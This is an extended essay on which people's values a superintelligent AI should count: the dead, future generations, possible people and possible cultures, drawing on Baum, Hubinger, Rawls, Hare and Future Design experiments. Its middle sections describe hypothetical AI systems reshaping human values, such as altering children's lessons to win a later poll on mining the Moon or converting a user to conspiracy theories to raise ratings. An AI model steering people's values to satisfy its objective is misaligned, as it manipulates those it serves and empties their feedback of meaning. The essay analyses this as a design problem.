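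Giving everyone equal weight has strange results, though. Perhaps half of all children in the past died before the age of five, so a very large share of the people counted never formed adult values. An AI could count the adults they might have become, but those adults never existed, which makes them more like possible people than dead ones. If it leaves these children out, the view in the example rises only to about 25%. A related question is whether the length of a life should matter. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom discusses whether preferences in general should count for more the longer someone holds them. If so, a person who held a view for sixty years would count for more than one who held it for six months, and giving everyone equal weight would be the wrong method.

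Under equal weights, the living could also almost never change the world they have to live in against the wishes of the dead. That is a good reason to give each living person more weight, but it doesn't determine how much more. The view in the example would keep its majority only if each dead person counted for less than about a fortieth of a living one. Designers could instead give the dead as a group a fixed share of the influence. Support for the view would be 40% if that share were half, and 56% if it were a tenth. A modest fixed share seems easier to defend than one vote each, because it gives the dead some influence without letting them dominate. But its size would be a political choice, and people who already knew what the dead thought would choose the size that suited them.

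### Finding out what the dead valued

All of this assumes that we can find out what the dead thought. Their writing is the obvious source, and language models offer a new way to search it. For ProgressGym (2024), Tianyi Qiu and colleagues used nine centuries of text to produce 18 historical language models. They set tasks that test whether an AI can follow changing values, predict the next change, and handle the way AI and human values influence each other. They wanted to study moral progress so that AI systems wouldn't lock in today's mistakes, and they weren't proposing to give the dead a vote. The same year, Michael Varnum and colleagues suggested that psychologists could question models trained on historical text, since they can't survey the people who wrote it.

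In 2025 and 2026, developers also trained language models only on text from before a cutoff date. An ordinary model is trained on later writing too, so when asked to answer as a Victorian would, it may give the opinions that modern writers attribute to Victorians. A model trained only on text from 1900 or earlier can't do this, though it can still be wrong about the many Victorians who never published anything.

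For most of history, few people could write, and those who could were more often rich, male and urban than their neighbours. Later generations kept only some of what they wrote. Monks copied the books they valued, while any letters between farmers' wives were mostly lost. Suppose 2% of a generation wrote, and 80% of the writers approved of some practice but only 10% of everyone else did. True support would be about 11%, but a model that learned only from the writers would estimate it at about 80%. Collecting more text by the same writers wouldn't correct the error. If the practice were slavery, the model would have learned mostly from people who might own slaves and very little from the people enslaved.

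Many of the dead left no text. On PRB's figures, about half of the dead were born before 1 CE, and about 87% before 1650. Archaeologists can learn something about the values of people without writing from their graves, tools and houses. A grave full of beads suggests that somebody cared about the person buried there, but it doesn't show what that person would have thought about liberty. Demographic estimates also disagree about when a typical human lived. PRB's count puts the midpoint of all births not long after 1 CE, while Random Lives puts it around 1121.

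A designer who believes that the dead have standing could reply that this is only a problem of measurement, and that a superintelligence would be far better than any historian at reconstructing them. It might be, but much of the evidence about individuals is gone, and even a superintelligence can't recover a conversation that left no trace. It would have to fill the gaps with assumptions about what people in each time and place were probably like. If each dead person had one vote, votes based on these guesses would make up more than nine tenths of the total. Anyone who could influence how the AI modelled the Bronze Age would then have far more power over the future than they could gain by persuading the living, so rival groups would have good reason to fight over the modelling.

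## The case for counting people not yet born

The case for counting people not yet born is simpler than the case for counting the dead. It takes a philosophical argument to explain how a decision made today could be bad for an ancient Roman, but someone born in 2200 will have to live with the results. If people should have a say in decisions that affect them, she arguably has a better claim than anyone now over 80. However, an AI that counted her would also help determine whether she is ever born and what she cares about.

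### The argument from numbers

Baum thinks it is extremely important whether future generations have standing, mainly because there could be so many of them. If 100 million people are born each year for the next million years, a small part of the time he expects Earth to stay habitable, that makes 100 trillion people, or about 12,500 for each person alive today. Baum fears that if an AI takes its values only from the living, they could use up nonrenewable resources and pollute the planet, leaving everyone afterwards to struggle with the damage, which he calls "an extreme intergenerational injustice."

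He is less worried about leaving out children, because their parents have a say and invest heavily in them. Parents will presumably also look out for the children they have next year, but people born in 2700 have no parents alive today to look out for them.

Baum's doubts about how much the living care for the future rest on figures that vary widely. Across 41 studies, estimates of the annual rate at which people discount the future ranged from −6% to infinity. At 3%, a benefit a century away counts for about a nineteenth of the same benefit today. At −6% it counts for nearly 500 times as much, and at an infinite rate it counts for nothing. Much of this variation seems to come from how researchers measured the rate. So an AI that counted only the living might neglect the future or sacrifice almost everything to it. Baum's prediction is therefore less certain than he suggests, but the unborn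 would still be poorly protected if their treatment depended on which questionnaire a designer chose.

A lot is at stake because the unborn are so numerous, but someone can accept that and still deny them a vote. If they get votes that count equally, the living have 0.008% of the total. As with the dead, anyone who wants the living to keep real influence has to limit the larger group's voting power, for example by giving it a fixed share.

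For the opposing view, Baum quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who in 1963 considered it "axiomatic" that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of its present members. Baum offers this as an example of the view that future generations may have no value, but Marglin's claim is narrower. It concerns whose preferences a government reflects, and present members may prefer that their descendants live well. The government would then consider the welfare of the unborn without drawing on their values.

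Marglin's axiom is close to true as a description of democracy, since nobody born in 2100 can vote today. It is harder to accept as a rule for a superintelligence. If a parliament ignores the people of 2100, they can later elect their own and repeal its laws. People born after an AI has settled the long-run future may never get that chance. Yudkowsky meant humanity to be able to replace CEV's starting procedure, but this helps later people only if they are born before the important decisions become permanent.

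People whose values already count can choose to count others. Baum points out that women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to let them have it. But those women already existed and had opinions. How an unborn person would vote depends on things that haven't happened yet, including what the AI does.

### How an AI could shape the people it serves

Suppose designers tell an AI to satisfy as many of the people who will be alive in 2200 as possible, and it has to decide whether to mine the Moon.

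1. The AI forecasts that if schools carry on as they are, 70% of people in 2200 will hold the Moon sacred and 30% will want mines. By leaving the Moon alone it would satisfy 70%.
2. The AI also runs the tutoring software that most children use. It forecasts that if the lessons describe the Moon mainly as a store of metal, 95% of people in 2200 will want mines.
3. Since 95% is more than 70%, the AI changes the lessons.
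4. In 2200 it polls everyone, finds that 95% want mines, and strip-mines the Moon.

The AI has told no lies and the final poll is accurate. The AI could also get a similar result without changing the lessons, by providing cheap housing where families favour mining so that those families have more children.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out the mathematics for a single person. In a standard model of decision-making, one fixed function scores everything the AI does. In the paper's model, the scoring function depends on the person's current state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. The paper gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates every later showing at +100. Over three rounds the total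 is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If the AI adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, it will convert him whenever it plans more than two rounds ahead.

Carroll and colleagues found that planning over a shorter period can reduce some of these incentives but can also create others. A shorter period isn't much use here, because the reason for counting the unborn is to plan for the long run.

Asking people whether they are satisfied won't reveal the problem. In the Moon case, the people of 2200 would call the AI a success. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that an AI satisfying people's expressed preferences may be respecting their choices, or it may have shaped what they want.

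In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) warned that the values an AI already has can lead it to manipulate how it learns others. He reported a full solution for agents that assign probabilities to the goals they might have. Removing the motive to manipulate is worthwhile, but the AI will still influence what people value. Even with no interest in changing anyone's values, it will teach children, design cities and cure diseases, and people who grow up with these changes will value different things from people who don't.

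An AI can also change the values of living people, but its designers can record those values before switching it on. It can't change what the dead valued. People born after it is switched on have no earlier values to record.

### Why there is no fixed list of future people

A designer can't settle who the future people are first and work out their values later, because who is born depends partly on what the designer chooses. Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, and if their parents had conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. Any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, hardly anyone alive would have existed under a different policy.

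In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described what he called the non-identity problem. He imagined a community that uses up its resources instead of conserving them. People live slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries after that. But if the community had conserved its resources, the people of those later centuries would never have existed, because their ancestors would have had other children. As long as their lives are worth living, it is hard to say that the choice made them worse off.

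Parfit thought using everything up was just as bad as if the same people would have existed either way, and he looked for a principle that could explain this without identifying a victim. Baum's charge of injustice faces the same difficulty, because an AI could leave 100 trillion people poorer than a different 100 trillion would have been, without harming any of them. The worse outcome is a very good reason to object to the AI, but that objection doesn't require anyone in 2700 to have had a vote.

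One of Baum's examples illustrates a further problem with voting. Suppose technology could turn humans into posthumans, and most living people would rather stay as they are. Baum cites a poll in which most Americans opposed a range of human enhancements. An AI that counts only humans will never create posthumans, but one that also counts posthumans may find many votes for creating them, all from beings who will exist only if they win. Either decision would look right afterwards, because there would be either no posthumans to object or many who were glad to exist.

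The same thing happens on a smaller scale with ordinary births. If an AI is choosing between two plans, different people will be born under each, and each group may well prefer the plan that produces it. Considering both groups' preferences would mean counting people who will never exist, which is a much more radical proposal than counting future generations.

### Ways out of the loop

Designers could freeze the set of people the AI serves at a certain date, but if they include only people alive on that date, they are counting only the living. They could instead freeze a forecast. When the AI starts running, it would predict who will be born and what they will value, and serve those values whatever happens later. It would then gain nothing by changing what people are taught. But the forecast has to assume something about what the AI will do, since that affects who is born. If the AI then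 does anything else, it will be serving the wishes of a predicted population that doesn't exist, and the people actually born will have to live with the results.

An AI that serves frozen values also prevents people from learning. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses some unhealthy habits of thought. If the chatbot learns his preferences then and keeps serving them, it will encourage those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. If Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the same method would keep showing him conspiracy theories.

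Designers could avoid both problems by adding each generation to the base when it reaches adulthood. The AI would then serve real people and their current values, but it would have had 18 years to influence them before it asked what they wanted.

A more direct remedy is to count only the values that people would have had without the AI's influence. This works fairly well for Bob, because we can ask what he would want if the AI had left him alone. The same question may have no answer for a woman born in 2200, since her grandparents might never have met without the AI. Designers could ask what people in general would have valued in a world without AI, but several such worlds are possible. People would probably be more cautious in a world where governments banned AI than in one where engineers tried to build it and failed.

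Not all influence is bad. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that people's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and that an AI should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Suppose a girl learns to read from an AI tutor, and the books she reads lead her to give up her village's contempt for foreigners. A rule against counting AI-influenced values would exclude her new opinion but still count the contempt.

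Designers might therefore allow influence but limit it. They could ban lies, threats and anything addictive, but the AI could still influence people with accurate lessons about the Moon being full of metal. They could also cap the amount of change, but an AI allowed to shift support for a view by three percentage points per generation could still reduce it from 70% to 25% in 15 generations. Measuring the change from a fixed starting date would prevent this drift, but it would also let the people alive on that date constrain every later generation.

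Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences change, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. Each definition either encouraged undesirable influence or was so cautious that, in many settings, the AI's best action was to do nothing. They also noticed that influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same ratings. If we replace Bob's conspiracy theories with piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, the AI looks like a good teacher. An AI can't determine from the ratings alone which changes to allow, so someone has to judge, and only people alive when designers write the rule can do that. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing preferences.

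The loop does the least damage where the interests of the unborn hardly depend on how they grow up. Whoever they are, they will need breathable air and a climate that can grow food, and an AI can protect these without predicting anyone's opinions. If designers wrote in these protections, they would address much of what worries Baum without giving the unborn a vote. The protections would give the AI no guidance on the Moon, where opinions depend heavily on upbringing.

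### Letting living people stand in for the unborn

Nobody can survey people who don't exist yet, so Baum suggests measuring their views through living proxies. He thinks choosing the proxies would be difficult but no stranger than other problems of representation. Researchers in Japan have tested something similar in experiments they call Future Design.

Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016), in *Negotiating with the future*, put 180 students into groups of three and arranged the groups in chains of five "generations". Each group had ten minutes to decide how much money to take. The first group in each chain could take 3,600 yen or 2,700 yen, and taking the larger sum cut both amounts on offer to the next group by 900 yen. Later groups faced the same choice with whatever remained. In 35 of the groups, the researchers told one member to negotiate on behalf of later groups, though that member's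 pay still came from the present group's money. The other 25 groups had no member with this role.

Of the 35 groups with a stand-in, 21 (60%) took the smaller, sustainable sum, compared with seven of the 25 groups without one (28%). These were separate groups, so the comparison doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. The stand-ins also seem to have persuaded other members of their groups. Of those members whose final opinion was clear, 54% favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in groups without a stand-in.

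Most of the difference came from groups with at least one member who was not "prosocial", meaning generally concerned with other people's outcomes as well as their own. Among these groups, 13 of the 21 with a stand-in chose the sustainable option, compared with none of the nine without one. The stand-in made little difference in groups whose three members were all prosocial.

Kamijo and colleagues warned that Japanese students taking instructions from professors may have felt pressure to play the part well, and that participants could see the later "generations" sitting in the waiting room. The main statistical test also treated all 60 groups as independent, although each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. With only 12 chains, the gap between 28% and 60% is encouraging but imprecise.

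Later studies have mostly found the same effect, but smaller. Shahen, Kotani and Saijo (2021), in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations*, adapted the game for one person. Participants imagined belonging to the next generation, made a request to the present one, and then chose from their own position. This made them 15.8% more likely to choose sustainably, according to Kuo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax*. Kuo and colleagues also ran an online experiment in Taiwan, with 950 valid responses, and found that imagining future generations raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax by 11%, though nobody in the survey had to pay the tax. They also report that stand-ins in Bangladesh had a marked effect in rural areas but little in the city, and that in another study,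 imagining future generations did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

Living people also care which future people will benefit. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* reports two experiments, with more than 3,000 participants in total, in which people chose more sustainably when future members of their own group would gain and more selfishly when outsiders would. This held both for groups the experimenters made up and for Japanese and Chinese nationality. If people from one country stood in for future generations, they might therefore argue mainly for that country's descendants.

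These experiments measured what living people chose, and none could test whether a stand-in knows what future people will want. In the game with yen, nobody had to find out, because later groups would obviously prefer more money. A stand-in for the people of 2200 would mostly be guessing whether they will want the Moon mined.

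## The case for counting all possible human cultures

A designer who tries to count future people also has to consider people who will never be born, because each plan the AI could choose would lead to different births. Evan Hubinger proposed deliberately counting such people, along with everyone who would have lived if the past had gone differently. He made the proposal in a short online comment, and some of the best objections are in the replies.

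### The proposal

Hubinger began by saying that he doesn't think these questions matter much for aligning present-day AI, and that he would leave them as far as possible to future people and AIs, ideally to the AIs. He reasoned that nobody will need an answer before superintelligence exists, and that by then people will either trust AIs to think about it better than they can or be doomed whatever they choose. He doubts there will be a middle case, in which a superintelligence is benign enough to use for some tasks but not to defer to, though he can imagine one with AIs nearer the human level.

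The disclaimer is fair as advice about what researchers should work on this year. But an AI that people trust to decide whose values count must already have values to decide with, and it got those from somebody. One person who replied also thought the subject deserved attention now. They suspected that many people pushing AI forward see no reason to slow down because they can't imagine a good world afterwards.

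The proposal has two steps.

1. The AI extrapolates the volitions of the people now alive, but only to find out what they would count as human.
2. It then extrapolates the volitions of everyone who fits that description, whether or not they exist, and acts on the result.

Hubinger wrote that the first step would be to decide which "mathematical objects" count as human. He needs this phrase because a description of a person can exist without the person, just as someone can write down a chess game that nobody has played. The reference class can therefore include a woman who died in 1200, one who will be born in 2200, and one who would have been born if her grandmother had caught a different train. In the Moon case, the living would first decide who can vote on the mines, and would then probably be a tiny minority in that vote.

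Hubinger acknowledges that ordinary CEV might do the same thing if living people wanted it to, but he prefers to fix both steps beforehand to remove bad incentives. He admires Yudkowsky's aim of giving nobody a reason to fight over the AI's starting procedure, but thinks a base of living people doesn't achieve it because people can manipulate who is alive. He also objects that such a base depends on chance and could be unjust to people outside it.

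### Changing who is alive

In Hubinger's example of nonviolent manipulation, someone who likes one group's values could try to extend the lives of only that group's members. Suppose two groups each have a million births a year and everyone lives to 80, so each has 80 million members. If a treatment then lets one group's members live to 120, that group will eventually have 120 million members, or 60% of the total, without anyone having died early or changed their mind. The treatment would make no difference under a rule that counted everyone ever born, because each person would count once however long they lived.

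*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys ways people could rig an AI that follows society's values. The crudest is for someone who wants the AI to adopt their ethics to kill everyone who disagrees. The AI then correctly reports what the survivors value and acts on it. Baum notes that a rule that counts everyone alive excludes the dead, so the killings don't make the count less accurate. To treat them as wrong, the designer has to rely on the law or on a moral theory that doesn't depend on adding up people's values.

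Laws against murder, and the number of deaths it would take, should usually prevent this. Baum thinks superintelligence could be an exception, because states might go to extremes to influence it. In his example, one country invests in AI research while another invests in weapons. The first country builds an advanced AI that gives standing to every living human. The second country then kills everyone in the first, and the AI follows the values of the killers. This could only happen after the AI is finished but before it can protect the people who built it, and that period may be short. But a government could misjudge its chances and attack anyway, and Baum worries most about a miscalculation that brings catastrophe on everyone, including the attacker.

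Births can also change the count. Baum cites Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the many countries that have forcibly sterilized people to keep certain groups small. He doesn't suggest that these governments had AI in mind, but one that did could use the same methods. If a group with 40% of the population has three children per couple while everyone else has two, it will have half of all births in the next generation and 60% in the one after. This would take about half a century, so it would tempt only people who expect a long wait for superintelligence.

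Past genocides affect which values an AI would find by polling people alive today. Indigenous peoples were once the only inhabitants of the Americas, and Baum thinks that without genocide they might be a large majority there now. He grants that imported diseases might have killed a great many of them even if Europeans had meant no harm, so nobody can put an exact figure on the loss. He also holds that Indigenous peoples tend to value nonhumans and future generations for their own sake more than other peoples do. This generalizes about a great many societies, but if it is even roughly right, an AI that polls the living will give less weight to both because of the killing. Baum argues that designers who make no allowance for this history are accepting the principle of "might makes right."

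Baum doesn't propose counting people who never lived, but Hubinger's reference class would make the allowance automatically, because it would include the people who would be alive now if the genocide had never happened.

Once people have fixed the definition of "human", nobody can add to that class or take anyone out of it. This prevents murderers from changing whose values the AI counts, but it also prevents reformers from doing so. Baum uses "manipulation" broadly enough to include teaching ethics and campaigning for women's right to vote, both of which he considers good. If every possible culture counts, a reformer who persuades her country to abolish slavery doesn't change the AI's count, because the class already included her country both with and without slavery. A supporter of Hubinger can answer that a sound argument against slavery should win people over during extrapolation anyway.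 That may be true, but the outcome then depends entirely on extrapolation working well, and nothing people achieve in the real world can make up for it if it doesn't.

### Fixing the list at a date

A simpler way to stop people from tampering with the base is to define it as everyone alive at one exact moment. One commenter pointed out that war and murder can already change who is alive, and that evil people already have reasons for both. The commenter added that a fixed moment may be necessary anyway, because an AI that had to start again at every birth and death might never finish extrapolating.

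If the cutoff date is in the future, people can change the population before it arrives. A past date works better, since killing someone now wouldn't take them off the list. The AI would have to reconstruct victims' values from records, but people who died last year left far better records than a Bronze Age farmer did. The main drawback is that a past date excludes young people. If the date is 2020 and the AI starts running in 2045, nobody under 25 counts. Groups would also argue over the date, and a people whose numbers have fallen since 1950 would have a good reason to ask for 1950.

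Even so, using a list of the people alive on a past date would remove most of the incentive Hubinger worries about, without requiring anyone to model people who never existed. It wouldn't correct for earlier killings, because a list from 2020 would leave out anyone killed before then. Baum mentions other protections that don't change whose values count, such as diplomacy to avoid war and designs that combine people's values with an independent moral standard like total happiness.

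Counting every possible human would also create new openings for manipulation. Living people still decide in step one what counts as human, so a faction could gain by killing those who would define it in a way the faction dislikes, although this would be a much less direct way to get what it wants. The people who write the procedure would have the most opportunities, because they would decide how to word the question in step one and how much weight to give each kind of possible person, and many answers are defensible. Baum warns that designers can choose "an ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason." Outsiders would have great difficulty checking a list of people who never lived, whereas they could check a list of living people against a census.

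Another commenter objected that fixing the procedure beforehand could itself start a fight. A faction that dislikes the procedure would have another reason to seek power, because it could change the procedure only by taking control before the AI runs. The commenter would start from living people and let the extrapolation widen or narrow the group, leaving less for a faction to seize.

Any fixed rule has this problem, including "everyone alive", but it gets worse as the rule counts more people. A rule meant to stop people from killing their rivals could easily give them a stronger reason to race those rivals. The country in the earlier example, with 1% of the world's people and a 20% chance of winning a race to superintelligence, had reason to cooperate only if the race was more than 95% likely to destroy everyone. If counting possible people cut its share to 0.01%, that threshold would rise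 to 99.95%, ignoring any possible people who would agree with the country.

The threat of manipulation is therefore a good reason not to let the base depend on who is alive when the AI starts, but a much weaker reason to include people who never lived.

### The luck of being alive

Suppose a woman dies in a car accident on Monday and the AI starts running on Tuesday. Under the usual rule, her values don't count, but those of her sister, who stayed at home, do. Hubinger asked about people who died recently, people about to be born, and people in nearby Everett branches. Everett branches come from an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in its own branch of reality, so some branches have histories much like ours but with different people. Someone who doubts that these branches exist can think of them as ways history could have gone.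 Hubinger thought that who ends up in which group depends a lot on chance, and that this chance shouldn't matter morally.

Luck also partly determines when superintelligence arrives. A commenter on LessWrong thought that modern Westerners would probably hate a world run on the extrapolated values of Europeans alive in 1300. If that is right, our descendants might hate a world run on ours.

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), seems at first to support Hubinger. He asked which principles people would choose to live under in an imagined "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that kept them from knowing their class, their talents, their idea of a good life or their generation. He wanted to cancel the effects of chance circumstances that set people against one another, and he wrote that a fair agreement has to correct for "the arbitrariness of the world."

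Yet Rawls refused to think of the original position as a gathering of everyone who will ever live, and still less of "everyone who could live at some time." He thought either version would "stretch fantasy too far" and stop being a natural guide to intuition. He also didn't need the extra people, because nobody behind the veil knows anything that distinguishes them from anyone else, so the same arguments convince them all and one person can reason for everybody. Rawls dealt with luck by removing information from the people already there, rather than by adding people as Hubinger would.

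An AI can't simply copy Rawls's method. His parties don't know what they value, while an AI that acts on human values has to find out what those values are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls meant the thought experiment to produce principles for judging constitutions and other arrangements. Such principles might include equal freedom for every religion, but they wouldn't settle whether to mine the Moon. If the answer has to come from people's actual values, it matters which people the AI asks, and Rawls's reason for asking only one person no longer applies.

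Rawls's worry about fantasy is also less serious for a superintelligence, which doesn't need a natural guide to intuition. But living people would have to accept the rule, and Rawls thought the grounds for a public view of justice should be evident to everyone where possible. He preferred a view that didn't depend on elaborate calculations about "a vast array of theoretically defined possibilities." Hubinger's second step fits that description. Most people could understand why their neighbours have a say, but they would have to trust that the AI had correctly worked out the wishes of trillions of people who never lived.

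Rawls faced a difficulty similar to the problem with counting only the living. The parties behind his veil of ignorance know that they are contemporaries, though not which period they live in, so they could agree to save nothing for later generations. Rawls solved this by making the parties care about their descendants, rather than by including the descendants among the parties. In this report's terms, later generations became objects of concern but not sources of values.

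Other critics accept that luck determines who counts but don't think anyone can remove it. One commenter imagined two ways of running the extrapolation that differ only in a few details. Both might lead to kind and pleasant worlds, yet someone who favours one might consider the other less than a tenth as good. Another commenter thought we should be happy with many possible futures, and that some arbitrariness is part of what goodness is. If luck also affects the result at many other points, removing it from the list of voters achieves less than Hubinger hopes. That doesn't make it pointless, since people try to make juries fair even though the weather may affect a juror's mood.

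Hubinger's proposal also depends partly on luck, because the living decide what counts as human, and it is luck that they are deciding rather than the people of 1300. A commenter imagined that Rome had survived and taken over the world, and argued that a Roman superintelligence should follow the extrapolated values of Romans. The commenter expected this to produce a very good world that contained some things we would dislike. But if Romans carried out step one, they might define "human" in a way that left out their slaves. Reflection might prevent this, but the proposal depends on their getting the definition right. The argument from luck may also extend beyond humans. If it doesn't matter morally which history happened, it is hard to see why it should matter that our ancestors, rather than some other animals, developed language.

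Luck is not always unfair, either. If ten people have equal claims to a house and draw straws for it, the nine who lose have no complaint as long as nobody cheated. Being alive when the AI starts might be like drawing the long straw. This defence works for the woman in the car accident, but not for peoples whose numbers are small because someone killed their ancestors. The argument from luck therefore seems strongest where people are missing because of a crime. A designer who accepted it only in such cases could count destroyed cultures and what they would have become, without counting every culture that could have existed. It would be hard to decide which losses to include, as Baum's remarks about disease in the Americas suggest.

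### Whether a possible person can be wronged

Hubinger worries about "tyrannies of the present", in which living people adopt policies that are radically unjust to future people or even to possible people who never come to exist. Future people will at least live with the results, but to include people who never exist, he needs some reason to think they can suffer an injustice.

The all-affected principle from political philosophy might help. Fung and Gray (2024) describe it in *The All-Affected Principle* as the idea that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether "affected" should mean people whose interests the decision actually, probably or possibly affects.

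Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, argued for the widest reading of the all-affected principle. Suppose a town is voting on a dam that would flood a village downstream. The villagers are affected only if the town builds the dam, so whether they are affected depends on the result. But the result depends on who votes, so nobody can use it to decide who votes. Goodin proposed including everyone whom any possible decision could affect, which would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that his is the only coherent reading, but points out that the principle then can't tell democracies where to draw their boundaries, which was its original purpose. The paper adds that if people get a say because of their interests, it isn't obvious that everyone's say should be equal.

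This seems to suit Hubinger, because a superintelligence could affect almost anyone. But when Goodin speaks of people who are possibly affected, only the effect is uncertain. The villagers exist whether or not the town builds the dam. Goodin's argument would include a woman who was never born because her grandparents never met only if bringing someone into existence, or failing to, counts as affecting them. Even then, it would include only people whom the AI could still create. It wouldn't obviously include those who would have lived by now if a plague had spared their ancestors, since the AI can't change the past.

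In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that we can't affect people who live several generations after us, apart from those whom our ordinary concern for close descendants already covers. He welcomes this conclusion because it lets democracies accept the all-affected principle without having to give votes to people who can't cast them. The claim is easier to understand in light of Parfit's non-identity problem, since our choices help determine who those people will be, though it sounds absurd if "affect" means having any influence on someone's life. If he is right, the principle can hardly include people who will never exist, since we can't affect even these distant people who certainly will.

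The British philosopher R. M. Hare gave a more direct reason to consider possible people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains his method with a case about debt. One man, A, owes money to B, who owes money to C, and the law lets creditors put debtors in prison. B can decide to imprison A, but if he says that he *ought* to, he commits himself to a general rule under which C ought to imprison B. He probably can't accept that. Even if B has no debts, he must be willing to apply the rule to himself in an imagined case where he does. Hare concluded that anyone making a moral judgment has to give equal weight to the preferences of everyone the rule would affect, in all situations "actual or possible."

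Hare (1975), in *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, applied this to people who don't yet exist. Most of us are glad that nobody ended the pregnancy that led to our birth. If we should treat others as we are glad that others treated us, then, other things being equal, we shouldn't end a pregnancy that would lead to a life like ours. The same reasoning applies to conceiving a child. Hare also considered parents who must choose between continuing a pregnancy that will probably produce a severely disabled child and ending it so they can have a healthy child later. He compared the interests of the two possible children as if both already existed. In *Possible People* (1988), he held that denying existence to a merely possible person can harm them.

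Few philosophers have followed Hare that far. One well-known objection is that, on his view, a happy couple who have room for a child but don't want one would be doing something wrong. Each child a couple has also takes the place of millions they could have conceived instead, so if never existing is a harm, every birth harms millions. Hare could reply that these losses are unavoidable and that only the total matters, but it still seems strange to call them injuries to anybody. A person has to be in some condition to be worse off, and someone who never exists isn't in one. This is a stronger version of Partridge's complaint about the dead, since the dead at least existed once.

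Hare's method may not support his conclusion either. B can imagine owing money because he could come to owe it, but nobody could come to be a person who never existed. A critic can adopt the rule "consider only people who exist at some time", which names nobody and applies to everyone alike, and can accept it in every situation he could ever be in. Hare would answer that the possible person has preferences in the situation where she exists. But there she has been born, so nobody has thwarted her wish to live, and if she is never born she has no wish to thwart. Never existing seems similar to being a stove or a mountain. Hare said he could consider being one, but that doing so would be idle because he couldn't care what happened to him if he were.

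An AI raises a further problem. Suppose that in some other history, a people hold the Moon sacred. They presumably care about the Moon in their own sky. Mining ours does nothing to theirs, so it doesn't go against their wishes unless they also want every possible Moon left alone. One of the people who replied to Hubinger took a similar line about other Everett branches. Their inhabitants don't exist in this branch, and if our values include being fair to them, CEV should already reflect that. If they want something done here, they can bargain for it. (Such a bargain would have to work without any contact, with each side predicting what the other would do.)

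Anyone who uses Hare's method to include possible people among those who count also accepts its rule for combining preferences, which requires an AI to satisfy as many as it can and give more weight to stronger ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is unclear which preferences Hare meant to include. If they include wishes about matters that will never affect a person's own life, such as the neighbours' diet or sexual habits, then counting possible people would add an enormous number of preferences about how everyone else should live.

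### From possible people to possible cultures

Hubinger wrote about which individuals count as human, and didn't mention cultures. Counting cultures instead makes his idea easier to defend, because most differences between possible people have little effect on what they value. The child a couple would have had a month later would still have gone to the same school and probably learned the same religion. But the same baby could grow up to want very different things in medieval Kyoto than in modern Lagos. For example, every healthy person gets hungry, but French and American attitudes to food are quite different. Studying one unfamiliar society would therefore teach us more about the full range of human values than studying many possible siblings in a familiar one.

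Counting cultures also avoids some of the difficulties with counting possible people. A defender doesn't have to claim that a culture which never arose is a victim, or that failing to create it was wrong. They can argue instead that living people hold only a few of the sets of values humans could hold, that accident and violence strongly influenced which ones survived, and that an AI acting permanently on behalf of humanity shouldn't treat those few as the whole. This is the argument from luck, and it no longer depends on Hare. But it gives up Hubinger's charge of injustice, at least for cultures that never existed. If ignoring them wrongs no one, the case for including them has to be that the AI would get a better or more representative idea of human values, and people who are happy with the values they have may not find that very urgent.

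If each culture counts once, a people of 500 has as much influence as a people of a billion, and a government can't gain influence by raising one group's birth rate or sterilizing another. Whether each culture should count once, and how to tell where one ends and another begins, are separate problems.

Counting cultures can leave out individuals. People have extrapolated volitions, but it isn't clear what it would mean for a culture to know more or understand itself better. In a society that keeps slaves, the slaves and their owners share a culture but want different things from it. To count both, the AI would have to extrapolate each individual's volition within each culture and then combine the results, so it would still have to model possible people. The cultures would then affect only how much weight each person gets.

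A wider base also brings in more cruelty. *Managing risks while trying to do good* observes that a moral view like "heretics deserve eternal torture in hell" has been common in many times and places. Such a view probably appears in many possible histories too. A view that only a small minority of living people hold could have far more adherents among all possible cultures, which would worsen Cederborg's problem of bargaining with people who want to harm others. Supporters of the wider base have to hope that people would give up such views on reflection.

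The commenter who suggested bargaining with other branches had a related fear that humans from "very odd branches" would outvote everyone who lives here. They considered counting only humans whose values are compatible with those of our own history, but admitted that this was weak and arbitrary. It would also make the result depend again on which history happened to be ours.

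## The case for a diverse future for its own sake

A person can want the future to contain many cultures without giving weight to the values of merely possible cultures. Someone who values diversity for its own sake would choose a future with a thousand different societies over one with a single very good society, even if people would be equally happy, healthy and free in both.

Most familiar arguments for diversity value it for its effects rather than for its own sake. If many societies try different ways of living and one makes a terrible mistake, the others may survive to learn from it. The economist Robin Hanson worries about a single global culture for a similar reason, because when few separate cultures remain, little competition is left to weed out harmful changes. A commenter on his blog compared a single culture to putting every egg in one basket. Another pointed out that this protection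 has a large downside, since most new cultures, like most mutations, will be worse than the old ones, and nobody can tell in advance which of the bad ones will look good in fifty years.

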